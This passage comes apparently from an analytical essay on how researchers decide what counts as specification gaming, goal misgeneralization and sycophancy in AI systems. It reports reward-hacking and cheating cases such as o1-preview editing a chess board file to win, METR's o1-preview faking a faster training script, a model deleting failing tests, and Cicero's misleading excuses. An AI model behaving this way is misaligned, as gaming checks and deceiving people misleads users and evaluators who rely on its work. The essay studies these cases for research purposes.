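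The NetHack entry has the firmest basis, because anyone can look up how to win the game. The StarCraft entry depends more on who is judging it. The agents were rewarded for winning, and their side did win more often once the built-in AI took over. That could satisfy someone who only wanted to win battles, but it was useless to the researchers, who wanted to train agents that could fight.

*AI Finds A Way* classifies the walking robot as reward hacking, but its own account of the case makes that label doubtful. In the standard task, the simulator ends the trial when the robot's torso drops too low. The researchers removed this rule to see what their algorithm would find without it. The algorithm searched for variety, measured by how much of the time each foot touches the ground, and the researchers had assumed that a value of zero was impossible. The robot got close to zero for both feet.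 This was a good answer to the problem they had posed, and it fails only by the benchmark's usual purpose of making a humanoid robot walk upright, which they had set aside.

In the fusion case, which the collection discusses under scientific discovery, a neural network learned to control the magnetic coils of a reactor at the Swiss Plasma Center in Lausanne. The controller did its job, and the physicists there were surprised that its method worked at all. But they asked the researchers not to use the method again, because it put so much mechanical strain on the reactor that the reactor might eventually break. The researchers then retrained the controller without those coils. The physicists objected only after seeing the result, but if asked beforehand whether the controller was free to damage the reactor, they would have said no. It is less clear what the hide-and-seek designers would have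 said about riding on boxes, since it exploits a quirk of the simulator that lets agents push themselves along when they are not on the ground.

A collection can also overlook a possible case of gaming because it judges behavior by whether it wins. Cicero, Meta's program, plays Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Its developers set it up so that its messages matched its plans. When an honest message would have hurt its position, Cicero often sent nothing, and it sometimes opened the next round by apologizing for not having seen the other player's message in time. The excuse worked well, and *AI Finds A Way* counts this behavior among the strategic successes, which is reasonable if the aim was to win. Someone who wanted an honest negotiator would say that Cicero had found a gap in its honesty training.

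People agree more easily that a solution is gaming when the success is fake. In Minecraft, an agent found a way to make an item appear in its inventory without crafting it. The reward function counted the item, but the agent could not use it to make anything else. In NetHack, an agent was scored as reaching a character called the Oracle in 40 percent of its attempts. It had actually stayed on the first level and eaten a monster that causes hallucinations, which made other monsters sometimes look like the Oracle. An evolutionary algorithm meant to design a circuit with a steady rhythm instead built a radio receiver, which picked up signals from nearby computers. The signals seemed steady during the two milliseconds that the scoring function sampled, but an oscilloscope showed that their frequency kept changing.

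In each of these cases, a further check shows that the system did not achieve the result, and people with quite different aims can accept that check. Calling them gaming still assumes that somebody wanted a usable tool or a steady signal, but hardly anyone would want the fake instead. No such check can settle the cases of the boxes and the coils, because the seekers did reach the hiders and the plasma was stable. To call these solutions gaming, someone has to specify which methods the system was allowed to use.

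### From the developer's aim to the user's aim

The developers gave the boat and the robot arm only a reward, without stating the aim behind it. A language model gets its task in words, often from a user who had no part in training it. Its solution is then judged against the user's aim, which the prompt expresses at least in part.

*Confusion around the term reward hacking* separates two senses of "reward hacking" that differ in their proxy and reference. In misspecified-reward exploitation, the proxy is the reward function used in training, and the reference is what the developers wanted. In task gaming, the proxy is a measure of success that the model knows about, such as a set of tests, and the reference is what the user wanted. Identifying misspecified-reward exploitation requires knowing the reward function that trained the model as well as how the model behaves.

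Exploiting a faulty reward function and cheating on a user's task often occur together, since a model rewarded for cheating on coding tasks in training may go on to cheat on a user's task. But each can occur alone. A reward model might give higher scores to responses with the word "genuinely" than the developers intended, and a model that learns to overuse the word has not cheated on anybody's task. Training on documents about reward hacking can also lead a model to game tasks even though it was never rewarded for doing so. The distinction matters because developers can repair a faulty reward function, but if the habit came from somewhere else, they may have to make the model more willing to admit that it can't complete a task.

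The post gives an example of task gaming from METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. METR's researchers asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a training script run faster without changing what the script did. After several failed attempts, the model replaced the training with a copy of an existing model plus some random noise. This shortcut violated the instruction to keep the script's behavior the same. For the later tests described in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR first tried its tasks on people and AI agents to make sure the instructions were clear. That gives the reference for intended behavior some support beyond the researchers' own opinion.

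Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher whom the post cites, denies that this kind of behavior is reward hacking. He argues that the boat did receive a high reward for going in circles. But if a user asks OpenAI's o3 to debug some code and it deletes a test that the code fails, Byrnes sees no objective on which it has scored well. The user won't give it a good evaluation, because the user did not want it to cheat. It hasn't satisfied the wording of the request either, since deleting a test is not debugging. If the user had added "don't cheat", the model would have done the opposite of what its specification required. Byrnes would rather call this lying and cheating. If people think that rewards for cheating in training caused it, he wants them to state that as a hypothesis instead of implying it by calling the behavior reward hacking.

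The reply to Byrnes distinguishes the goal, which is what a person wants the model to do, from the proxy, which is how the person measures it. If an evaluator runs the tests and records a pass, the model has scored well on that proxy, whether or not anyone trains it on the score. Suppose someone builds a set of automatically scored tasks, and a friend runs a model on them. The model gets a high score in a way the builder did not want. It would be strange if the builder had to ask whether the friend was training the model before calling this gaming. The reply concedes, however, that the proxy is unclear when a user types a request and nobody scores the result. If the model then edits the tests without fooling the user, it has not gamed a specification.

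Both sides accept that the user did not want the test deleted. They disagree about whether the model had a specification to satisfy. Gaming requires a specification as well as a reference, and a plain request to debug some code may provide only the reference. Byrnes is therefore right about the plain request, and the reply is right about the scored evaluation. If an evaluator scores the tests and also writes "don't cheat", the score can reward what the instruction forbids, and whether deleting the test is gaming depends on which of them we call the specification.

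A coding task by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues has both a specification and a reference, but the reference is open to question. The researchers had a language model alter one test in each programming problem so that only a wrong output would pass it. The model under study has three attempts and sees the test results after each one. It counts as gaming if its program passes every test, including the altered one. Most users would probably prefer to hear that a test is faulty, but the model's task is to write code that passes the tests, and some programmers treat a project's tests as defining what the code should do. The reference is much clearer in the version where the researchers told the model that it could withdraw without submitting anything if it noticed a mistake.

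### The chess study

In early 2025 Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies risks from AI agents, tested language models at chess and started a long dispute about what counts as gaming. It hypothesized that reasoning models trained with reinforcement learning would be more likely than earlier models to get around obstacles to reach a goal, even when people would prefer they didn't.

The researchers told each model to win against a powerful chess engine, playing Black and submitting its moves through a small program. The engine was Stockfish, which is far stronger than any human player or the models. They also invited the model to look around before starting. In longer general instructions, they gave it access to the command line and told it to try straightforward approaches first, but also to consider alternatives as it went along. The prompt didn't mention cheating or say that only legal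 moves would count.

The security expert Bruce Schneier reported the results in *More Research Showing AI Breaking the Rules* (2025). The researchers ran hundreds of trials with each model between January 10 and February 13. OpenAI's o1-preview tried to cheat in 37 percent of its trials and DeepSeek's R1 in 11 percent. Only o1-preview succeeded, winning by cheating in 6 percent of its trials. In one game that it was losing, it wrote that the task was to win, "not necessarily to win fairly in a chess game". It then changed the file that recorded the positions of the pieces, which gave it a winning position, and the engine resigned.

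The researchers also varied the prompt. Before the study was published, TIME reported that, of the seven models tested, the older GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet attempted such tricks only after being told that normal play would not work. In other versions the researchers weakened the original prompt, for instance by leaving out the invitation to look around. Palisade Research later repeated the experiment with o3 and found a larger effect, and o3 still altered the game under the weaker prompts.

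The standard for intended behavior in this study is unusual because nobody involved needed to beat Stockfish. The chess researchers wanted to find out what the models would do, whereas OpenAI's researchers had assumed that a high score in the boat race would mean finishing the course. When the chess researchers call the behavior gaming, they are comparing it with what an imagined user who gave these instructions sincerely would want. The dispute is mostly about how to interpret that user's wishes.

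### Is it cheating to edit the board?

Critics of the study argue that editing a game file is cheating only in some social settings. It is cheating in an online tournament, or when someone is trying to impress a friend. But a programmer who edits the file to test whether Stockfish resigns correctly in a lost position isn't cheating anyone, and neither is a player who edits it to practice winning endgames. If a person locked in a room could get out only by beating a chess engine, few people would blame them for changing the position.

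On this view, the prompt made the situation look more like the locked room than the tournament. The instruction was to win, with no mention of playing fairly. The model had access to the files, no security measure blocked it, and it had little chance of winning by ordinary play. A clever person might well conclude that this was a puzzle about chess whose solution was to find another way to win. The first reader to comment on Schneier's post similarly suggested that the models had correctly worked out which game they were really playing.

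Other work by Palisade Research shows how much the setting matters. The organization tests AI agents in capture-the-flag contests, where competitors break into computer systems prepared for the purpose to find hidden pieces of text. AI agents solved 19 of 20 challenges in one contest. Getting past a system's defenses counts as success in these contests because every competitor knows that this is the task.

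The critics' main analogy is a homeowner who waves an arm at some scattered branches and asks landscapers to clear up the mess. If the landscapers also tear down a clean white gazebo nearby, something is wrong with how they take instructions, and other people should hesitate to hire them. Suppose instead that the nearby object is an unlabeled sculpture made of branches stuck in the ground. If the landscapers clear it away, that shows only that the homeowner gives poor instructions. The critics think the chess prompt was like the second case. They also object to the words "cheating" and "hacking", which suggest a fault in the model and led to headlines about untrustworthy AI.

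Defenders of the study reply that chess has well-known rules and that the models know them. Nearly everyone who asks for a game of chess expects legal moves, so a model should assume this unless it has reason not to. This is a good argument about what a typical user wants, but it doesn't fully answer the critics. The rules of chess are the same in a tournament and in a puzzle that merely involves a chessboard, so we can't tell from them which of the two the model was given.

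A second reply is that most of the models did not edit the board under the basic prompt. If the instructions had plainly invited it, more of them should have done so. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues defend their own tasks similarly. They acknowledge that some tasks may be ambiguous, but on most of them at least one model has a low rate of gaming, which suggests that the intended behavior can be recognized. This is some evidence that the instructions were clear, but a model may also leave the board alone because editing it never occurs to it. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet tried to edit it once they learned that normal play was hopeless, either because the hint gave them the idea or because they took it as permission.

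The third reply is that the instructions were incomplete, but that this is no objection, since specification gaming exists because instructions are always incomplete. Nobody dismissed the boat example because its reward function was badly written, and calling the behavior gaming never implied that the boat meant any harm. Users already tell AI agents to keep working until the tests pass, and it is useful to know what models do with such requests. Critics can accept all this and still ask whether the finding is about the model or the instructions. Even a sensible worker will produce an unwanted result if the instructions are vague enough, so collecting many such results reveals little about the worker.

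### What would settle the dispute

The argument about chess claims both that editing the board departed from what a user would have wanted and that it reveals a tendency in the model that would show up elsewhere, including where the instructions are clear. The first claim could be true and the second false, as with the landscapers who cleared away the sculpture.

To support the first claim, defenders would need the judgment of people who had no part in the study. One defender offered to bet that if ten people heard the experiment described without the words "cheating" or "hacking", more than half would say the model cheated. A strong majority would count heavily against the critics, who need readers to be divided or to think the move was allowed. A better test would show people only the prompt and ask what they would expect from a model that received it, because knowing that the model edited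 the board may influence what they think the prompt meant.

Testing the second claim requires experiments that change the instructions. If a model still edits the board when the prompt states that only legal moves count, ambiguity can't explain the editing, and the critics would have to give up their main point. If the editing stops, the critics would have good evidence that the model was filling a gap in the instructions, although users who leave such gaps would still have reason to care. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues ran this kind of test on their own tasks by telling models not to use the particular exploit. The rate of gaming fell almost to zero in the sales-quota task but much less in the coding tasks with a faulty test. The same change in wording might therefore stop gaming in one task but not in another, so we can't simply assume that the chess result resembles either one.

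Critics would also need to explain why o3 kept altering the game under the weaker prompts, which removed some of the cues that supposedly gave it permission. They could test their account by describing the game as a tournament or as a measurement of the model's chess strength. If the models edit the board in the puzzle but not in the tournament, they are responding to the social setting, as the critics maintain. If they edit it in both, the defenders have the better explanation. Whether models can tell what a user meant is a separate question, because a model might understand a request and still take the shortcut.

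## Can a goal misgeneralize when training never settled which goal was meant?

A goal can misgeneralize only if somebody wanted one result rather than another in the new situation. Training alone doesn't settle which result that is, because many goals earn the same rewards in training and lead to different behavior only in new situations. Designers often know which of these goals they meant, so they can correctly call the pursuit of a different one misgeneralization. In one well-known experiment, the researchers left the intended goal open, so whether the agent failed depends on which goal someone picks as the intended one.

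Goal misgeneralization is judged against a written reward function rather than the wishes of an imagined user, but it can still have the same problem as the chess study. The reward function determines what was intended in a new situation only if it gives a score there and the designers endorse that score.

### Two definitions

Langosco and colleagues consider an agent that has learned to maximize a reward R and is then placed in an environment different from training. They say its goal has misgeneralized if it still acts capably there but earns little reward because it appears to optimize a different reward, R′. They call R the "intended objective" and R′ the "behavioral objective", so the training reward is the intended goal by definition.

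To make "appears to optimize" exact, they compare two explanations of the path the system takes. The agent explanation starts from a list of possible rewards, weights each by how plausible it is beforehand, and works out how probable the path would be for something pursuing those rewards. The device explanation does the same with a list of fixed rules that have no aim. A policy's goal has misgeneralized if its reward in the new environment is low and, on average over its paths,

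p(path | agent) > p(path | device).

They checked this on a small grid where a policy had learned to reach a goal square. When the goal moved, a robust policy followed it, while a misgeneralizing policy went to the old square. The comparison gave both a 0.9999 probability of being an agent, and gave about 0.07 to a policy that got lost when its starting square moved. The measure therefore separates purposeful behavior from aimless behavior, as intended, but does not separate the robust policy from the misgeneralizing one. Only the reward on the new levels does that, so whether a policy counts as misgeneralizing depends on R being right about those levels.

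The definition by Shah and colleagues applies to any learning system. A scoring function s measures how well a network does on the training data, and two versions of the network can both score well there but behave differently elsewhere. A network is *capable* of a task if a little further tuning would make it perform the task well. Its behavior is *consistent with a goal* if it performs the corresponding task well without further tuning. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the network is capable of the intended goal but its behavior is consistent with a different goal. The intended goal is the one "given by scoring function s".

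This means that s must be defined in the test setting. It is defined for the agent that followed a bad guide around the colored spheres, because the agent loses points for visiting a wrong sphere no matter who leads, and it can see the penalties.

Another of their examples shows where such an answer can come from. An assistant learns to book flights from two of Alice's past choices. Both times she took the only nonstop flight, which left at night and was not the cheapest. She dislikes night flights and high prices, but she dislikes stops more. A reward function that favors expensive night flights fits her two choices just as well. The assistant happens to learn that one, and then books the flight she would like least. The scoring function counts how often the assistant picks what Alice would pick, so there is a right answer for every future list of flights. That answer comes from Alice's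 preferences, not from the two bookings. If she had no preference about night flights, the same two bookings could not establish one.

### What a few misplaced coins can teach

In the coin game, touching the coin gives a reward of 10 and nothing else gives any reward. That stays true after the coin moves away from the right-hand end, so the reward function still determines which behavior is rewarded on the new levels.

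An agent that ignores the coin will sometimes bump into it by accident. Langosco and colleagues therefore worked out how often an agent would miss an invisible coin, and found that their trained agents missed a visible one only somewhat less often. When Shah and colleagues repeated the experiment with their own agent, it earned nearly the same reward whether the coin was visible or not.

When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at a random location in just 2 percent of the training levels, the agents became much better at going for it. Doing this in a larger share of levels helped more.

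Those extra levels add information because only the coin is rewarded in them. A designer who wanted an agent that finishes levels, and who used the coin only to mark the finish, would have rewarded reaching the end in those levels. By that designer's standard, the original agent had learned the right goal, and the reward function became wrong when the coin moved. *Institutional AI* (2026), which cites the experiment as evidence that goals can emerge spontaneously, calls the coin "the actual objective". That is the natural reading of a game called CoinRun, and it matches the code, but nothing in the original training levels favored the coin over the finish.

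In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) built three maze games in which a mouse looks for cheese or opens chests. They varied the share of levels on which the true goal and a proxy goal, such as going to the corner where the cheese usually is, call for different behavior. With ordinary training on randomly drawn levels, the mouse misgeneralized in two of the games until that share reached about 10 percent. In the third, 1 percent was enough to prevent misgeneralization.

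Including rare levels that distinguish the two goals may not help. Suppose the reward for a level is at most 1 and only 1 percent of levels distinguish the goals. A mouse that fails all of those levels loses at most 0.01 in average reward, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best average reward can leave the mouse with the wrong goal.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues therefore concentrate training on levels with high *regret*, the gap between the best possible score and the score the mouse gets. A mouse that always runs to the corner has high regret on levels where the cheese is elsewhere, so the method trains on those levels more often. Their strongest version generalized correctly at every nonzero share of such levels they tried, down to 0.001 percent.

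Calculating regret, however, requires knowing how much reward the true goal gives on exactly those levels. Abdel Sadek and colleagues state this assumption and acknowledge that real reward functions may be wrong in such corner cases. They suggest future methods could treat the true goal as underspecified there. Their current method makes very good use of a decision about the cheese, but it requires the designers to make that decision beforehand.

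### The yellow gem and the red line

Langosco and colleagues also ran a maze experiment in which nobody had decided which goal was meant. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, placed at random each time. Then they put the agent in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red diagonal line, but no yellow line. It went for the gem 89 percent of the time (n = 102), not counting cases where it had to pass through the red line to get there. They write that the agent's behavior is goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems".

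The training reward does not say whether it was. Going to lines, going to yellow things and going to yellow lines all earn full reward in every training maze. The table shows what happens to the label as we change what the designer wanted and leave the agent's behavior alone:

| What the designer wanted | Value of the gem | Value of the red line | Is taking the gem misgeneralization? |
|---|---|---|---|
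| Lines of any color | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| Yellow things of any shape | 1 | 0 | No |
| Either kind of object | 1 | 1 | No |
| Yellow lines only | 0 | 0 | Depends on the definition |
| Nothing decided | None | None | No answer |

The 89 percent is a failure rate if the designer is building a robot that follows painted markings, but a success rate if the robot is meant to collect objects that someone has marked in yellow. A designer who would accept either object has no complaint.

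The row for yellow lines only takes the training reward literally. Neither object gives reward, so the agent's reward is low whatever it does. An agent that heads purposefully for the gem would then, strangely, count as misgeneralizing under Langosco and colleagues' wording. Shah and colleagues also require the agent to be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, and no agent can reach a yellow line that isn't there. The agent also has zero regret, because it could not have done better. The conditional about lines therefore adds a wish that the training reward does not contain.

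In the last row, the designer never thought about gems and wanted to know whether the agent could learn mazes, so the label is no better justified than it was for the student's robot arm. If the designer later decides that lines were what mattered, that decision sets a standard for future agents, but it is much less clear that it makes the earlier run a mistake.

Even without any of these stipulations, the experiment shows that the agent generalized by color more than by shape, and Langosco and colleagues also describe it this way. They add that a correct reward function was not enough to guarantee correct generalization, and that more varied training might be needed. Both remarks make sense if lines were the goal. But someone who wants to add mazes with gems and red lines to the training must first decide which of the two to reward.

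Researchers call cases like this *underspecification*. In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues retrained models, changing only the random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. The models did equally well on the usual tests but differently on new kinds of data. Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, found the same in a simplified version of the yellow-line maze. They trained 100 agents on the same reward with different seeds. Most preferred the yellow gem to the red line, but several had no preference. When the line was green instead of red, many agents chose the line and others chose the gem.

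A designer who wanted lines would therefore get a good agent from one seed and a bad one from another. Training is underspecified in this case because the rewards fail to convey the designer's goal. If the designer hasn't decided between gems and lines, the goal itself is unsettled, and more training data won't settle it. Ramanauskas and Şimşek separate the two cases by saying that misgeneralization occurred if the designer intended the goal to be a line.

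### Divided feedback

Language models may be trained on conflicting feedback. OpenAI trained InstructGPT on human preferences to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When someone asked it how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, it gave detailed advice. Shah and colleagues list this as a "possible example" of goal misgeneralization. They speculate that the training questions were mostly innocent, so "give an informative answer" earned the same rewards as "give an informative answer unless the question is harmful".

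The model may instead have done what its training rewarded. OpenAI had told its labelers, the people who compared the model's answers, to put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness during training. If they preferred informative answers even when the question was harmful, the model's goal did not misgeneralize. One of the researchers behind InstructGPT guessed that the labelers disagreed, with some preferring the harmful answer and others rejecting it. Shah and colleagues concluded that the case remains unclear.

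Much of the uncertainty is about what happened during training, and records could reduce it. If the labelers hardly ever saw such questions, goal misgeneralization is a good diagnosis. If they saw many and mostly rewarded the harmful answers, the rewards were at fault. The failure is harder to classify if the labelers disagreed about which answers to reward. A reward model trained on their choices still gives each answer a score, but the score may reflect only which labelers happened to see which questions. Goal misgeneralization is supposed to happen despite correct feedback, so people would first have to agree on what the correct feedback was.

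Retellings of the InstructGPT example can leave out this doubt. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) rightly calls the example speculative. It reports the conjecture that InstructGPT's answers resulted from goal misgeneralization rather than a faulty reward, but it doesn't mention the labelers' instructions. Most people would agree that a model meant to be harmless shouldn't help a shoplifter, but it is unclear whether InstructGPT's training ever included any signal to that effect.

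### Which goal does the behavior show?

The attributed goal, which an observer infers from the behavior, can also be uncertain, even when the intended goal is clear.

In a game that Shah and colleagues call Monster Gridworld, an agent earns a point for each apple and loses one when a monster catches it. Shields destroy monsters but earn no points. Agents trained on short, 25-step episodes almost always have monsters around, so they learn to collect shields. In a 200-step test, they often destroy all the monsters and then keep collecting shields at the expense of apples. The intended goal is still clear, since apples earn points and spare shields don't. The goal attributed to the agent is less clear, somewhere between "always prefer shields" and "prefer shields while there are monsters", because the agent does collect some apples.

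The coin agent raises a similar difficulty. It might have learned to move right or to reach the wall at the end of the level. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there, which favors "move right". But the training method also uses a second network, the critic, to estimate future reward, and the critic gave its highest values to positions at the wall. The goal an observer attributes to the agent could therefore depend on whether they study the critic or watch the agent's behavior.

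For the agent in the yellow-line maze, even "go to yellow things" may be the wrong description. A digital image stores yellow as a mixture of red and green, so an agent can find a yellow line by looking for either. Ramanauskas and Şimşek removed the background textures and tested agents on a red line against a green one, and roughly half preferred each. Those that most preferred the green line also tended to prefer the yellow gem to the red line, as expected if they were looking for green and barely detected the red line. This explained about 56 percent of the variation between agents, so other factors also played a part. One agent chose the green line over the red line and the red line over the gem, which suggests that it had learned something about shape.

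Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that no measurement can make goal attributions objective. When a mouse runs toward a piece of cheese, its goal might be that piece, any cheese, or relief from hunger. We can always add another condition to the description of the goal, and the same run will often fit both versions. They see a measure of goal-directedness as a measure of how well an observer's model fits a system, not of a property of the system itself. The agent-and-device comparison is open to this argument, because its result depends on which possible rewards the observer lists and how plausible each seems beforehand.

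Looking inside the system may not reveal which goal it has. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that is searching for cheese but is aware only of searching for something yellow. They say its goal depends partly on its surroundings. They also trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two tasks, and their classifiers did no better than chance at telling from a network's weights which task it had learned. They tried only two kinds of classifier on raw weights, so this is weak evidence that better tools would fail, but it does show that a goal can be hard to find in the weights.

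Many researchers would answer that an attributed goal only has to be useful for prediction, and Rajcic and Søgaard are open to this position. Victoria Krakovna, a co-author of Shah and colleagues' paper, says in an interview quoted in Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) that they use "goal misgeneralization" "maybe more as a shorthand". She says the system may just be following a wrong heuristic, and "we can't actually say that it has learned a goal". Hadshar calls the existing examples "open to interpretation" partly for this reason.

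The shorthand works well for the coin example. The agent runs past the coin whether it is pursuing the wall, the finish or the right-hand side, and neither definition requires us to say which. Uncertainty about the goal we attribute to the agent is therefore less of a problem than uncertainty about the intended goal. The label still applies when several accounts of the agent's goal are possible, as long as all of them differ from what somebody wanted.

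### If a reward does not state a goal

Both definitions take the intended goal from the function that scored the system in training. The alignment researcher Alex Turner denies that a reward function specifies a goal at all. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Turner argues that reward "chisels cognitive grooves into an agent" by strengthening whatever computations led to it. Rewarding an agent for putting trash away strengthens its habits of noticing trash and moving toward it, but the agent does not learn from the reward how good a clean room is. If the goal in every training level is the only red object, rewarding the agent for reaching the goal equally rewards it for reaching red objects. Turner's argument covers a family of training methods that includes the one Langosco and colleagues used for their coin and maze agents.

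A second essay, *Inner and outer alignment decompose one hard problem into two extremely hard problems*, adds that a reward function doesn't have to match the goal it is meant to teach. A trainer may reward something that nobody values for its own sake because doing so teaches a useful skill. For example, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to open chests with keys and rewarded it only for the chests. A small extra reward for keys might have helped it learn, although nobody wanted the keys themselves. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy see a danger in how reward functions often combine what people want with what they believe will get it for them.

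The forum question *when is reward ever the optimization target* reports that the writer Gwern disagrees with Turner and argues that many reinforcement learning algorithms do produce agents that aim at reward. Even if Gwern is right, the reward may not express what the designers want. In slides from 2026, de Font Reaulx takes a middle position, treating reward signals as observations of a hidden target, which makes them evidence about the goal rather than the goal itself. But evidence can be inconclusive, and the rewards for reaching yellow lines support "lines" and "yellow things" equally.

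Goal misgeneralization is by definition a failure that occurs despite a correct specification, so if Turner is right, we need to ask what "correct specification" means. It could mean that the reward function gave the right score in every training situation. In that sense, "10 points for lines" and "10 points for yellow things" were both correct in the maze, but they give the gem different scores. It could also mean that the function would give the right score in later situations. In that case, "right" means whatever the designers want in those situations, and the function is correct because it matches what they want.

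Turner would judge a reward function by the agent it produces, so he would consider the original coin reward a poor choice for those training levels, however accurately it scored each run. This view blurs the distinction between goal misgeneralization and specification gaming, because in both, training produced the wrong agent. Langosco and colleagues would still have a reason to distinguish them, because the agent scores well on the reward function in specification gaming but badly in goal misgeneralization, so developers have different things to fix.

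If the designers wanted the agent to get the coin and it runs past, something went wrong, even if Turner is right about what rewards are. Turner's argument is only a reason not to infer the intended goal from the reward function. We have to look instead at what the designers wanted.

### When the answer is obvious

The best defense of the label is that designers can often say what they wanted as soon as they see a new case. Shah and colleagues gave DeepMind's language model Gopher ten examples of a dialogue in which the computer asks the user for the values of an expression's two unknown variables and then evaluates it. When they gave it "6 + 2", it replied, "What's 6?" None of the examples had an expression without unknowns, but the question was obviously unwanted. The prompt had also told the model to give the answer once it knew the value of every variable.

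They also imagine an assistant that learned to schedule Alice's social life before the COVID-19 pandemic, when meeting friends meant booking restaurants. During the pandemic, Alice asks for a video call, and the assistant tries to persuade her to meet at a restaurant instead. Its training never distinguished "restaurants" from "wherever Alice prefers", but Alice can easily say which she meant.

This reply is convincing when the task has a purpose that carries over to the new case. The model's questions are meant to obtain missing information, so asking for the value of 6 is pointless. The assistant is meant to arrange meetings that suit Alice. Designers who understand such a purpose can apply it to situations they never considered. If several designers give the same answer when asked separately, before seeing what the system does, that is good evidence of a shared reference.

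The yellow line in the maze had no purpose that could settle which goal was meant. Langosco and colleagues chose the gem and the red line themselves and still wrote "if", so lack of foresight doesn't explain why the goal was unsettled. A designer who looked at the two objects and said "the line, of course" might be choosing the goal on the spot.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek ask whether a self-driving car might act differently in an area where school buses are red instead of yellow. Like the maze agent, a car trained only on yellow buses could have learned to respond to the color or to the kind of vehicle. Its designers may never have discussed red buses, but they would know immediately that the car should treat one as a school bus, because children get on and off it.

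## What is sycophantic agreement measured against?

Researchers measure sycophantic agreement against at least six standards: a known fact, the chatbot's own earlier answer, the answer it gives someone who has expressed no opinion, the answer that the user's evidence justifies, what other people would say, and what is good for the user in the long run. A reply can fail one of these and pass another. Sycophancy on factual questions is easier to judge than the maze agent's choice between a gem and a line. But on matters of taste, politics or comfort, the standard is as open to dispute as what a designer wanted.

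Suppose a museum opens at nine o'clock, and a user asks a chatbot when it opens. The chatbot answers nine and is 80 percent sure. The user says it opens at ten, and the chatbot switches to ten.

| Reference | What the new answer is compared with | Is the switch sycophantic? |
|---|---|---|
| Known fact | The museum's real hours | Yes |
| Earlier answer | What the chatbot said first | Yes |
| Neutral asker | What it tells users who mention no opinion | Yes |
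| Rational update | What the user's evidence justifies | Depends on how reliable the user is |
| Other people | What people would say in its place | No, if most would take the user's word |
| Longer-term interest | What would leave the user better off | Depends on what the user does next |

If the museum had just changed its hours to ten, the switch would pass the test in the first row, even though the chatbot would have said the same things with the same information.

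The survey by Batzner and colleagues sorts existing tests into five techniques, each with its own standard. Persona prompts describe the user and check whether the answers change to match, so they compare the answers given to different users. Direct questioning ("Are you sure?") compares a second answer with the first. Some tests put misleading words into a query, and others pair an image with a false description, so the standard is the facts or the picture. A second language model can also label the replies, using whatever definition of sycophancy is in its instructions. None of the surveyed studies measured how people perceive the replies, although the word "sycophancy" implies trying to win someone's approval.

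### Facts and earlier answers

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, gave seven language models multiple-choice questions with known answers. Before each question they placed a user's incorrect opinion, such as "I believe the right answer is B". The models chose the user's answer 63.7 percent of the time on average, ranging from 46.6 to 95.1 percent across models.

A model that doesn't know the answer may agree with a wrong opinion out of ignorance. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) therefore counts only questions that a model answers correctly both before and after the options swap places. The sycophancy rate is the share of these questions on which at least one wrong opinion flips the answer. This test is better because it compares the reply with the model's answer when no opinion is given, as well as with the fact.

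Some researchers judge agreement only by whether the user's claim is true. Wu and Wei (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Safety Probes*, created up to a million short conversations in which a user states a claim and the assistant agrees. They label the agreement sycophantic if the claim is false. For example, agreeing that Bruce Darnell served in the United States Army is not sycophantic, because he did, but agreeing that he served in the Marine Corps is. This rule is easy to apply at such a scale. But it misses an assistant's habit of agreeing with everything whenever the user happens to be right, and it mislabels an assistant that agrees with a false claim because it sincerely believes it.

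Comparing a model with its own earlier answer avoids some of these problems. Sharma and colleagues (2023) popularized the "Are you sure?" test in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*. In a later test, SycEval, a challenger rebuts the model's answer to a mathematical or medical question. A changed answer counts as sycophancy whether it goes from right to wrong or from wrong to right. SycEval reports the two directions separately but adds them together in its overall rate.

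*FIGS* (Pulipaka, Binkyte and colleagues, 2026) repeated this test on 400 questions with GPT-5.6-Luna. With GPT-4o as the grader, SycEval's method flagged 93 replies, but in 46 of them the model had corrected a mistake. With a newer grader, Gemini 3.8 Flash, the method flagged 40 replies. *FIGS*'s own automated judge, which reads the whole exchange, cleared 20 of those 40. The researchers checked the 20 by hand and found that nine were valid corrections. In the other eleven, the model had kept its correct answer but reworded it, and Gemini had marked the reworded version wrong.

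They also tried a method that counts how often a model changes sides during a debate. They applied it to 55 conversations in which the user supplies good new evidence partway through, so a model whose first view was mistaken should change it. The method recorded a change of side in 25 conversations, and their judge found nothing wrong with 14 of these. The judge also faulted nine conversations in which the model never changed sides, because the model had accommodated the user in other ways.

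*This Is a Good Paper, Right?* (2026), a study of 106 language models, points out that existing measures mostly record how much a model gives way to its users, with zero as the ideal. The model that gives way least therefore scores best, and the measures can't detect when a model has become biased towards disagreeing with its users.

### The answer to a neutral asker

In *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations*, Perez and colleagues (2022) gave language models descriptions of the user, such as a 38-year-old doctoral candidate in computer science at MIT. Larger models more often repeated the answer that the described user would prefer, according to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026). Tests of this kind compare a model's answer with the one it gives to a different user, or to the same question without the user's opinion. They don't require a correct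 answer, so they also work for political and other subjective questions.

However, it is not always a fault to give two askers different replies. A doctoral candidate may want a more technical explanation than a schoolchild, and Batzner and colleagues warn that tests using persona prompts can misclassify personalization as sycophancy. The reply to the neutral asker may also be the worse one. If a user has mentioned a nut allergy, the restaurant the chatbot recommends to everyone else may be unsafe for them, so that recommendation is not a valid standard for judging the reply they get.

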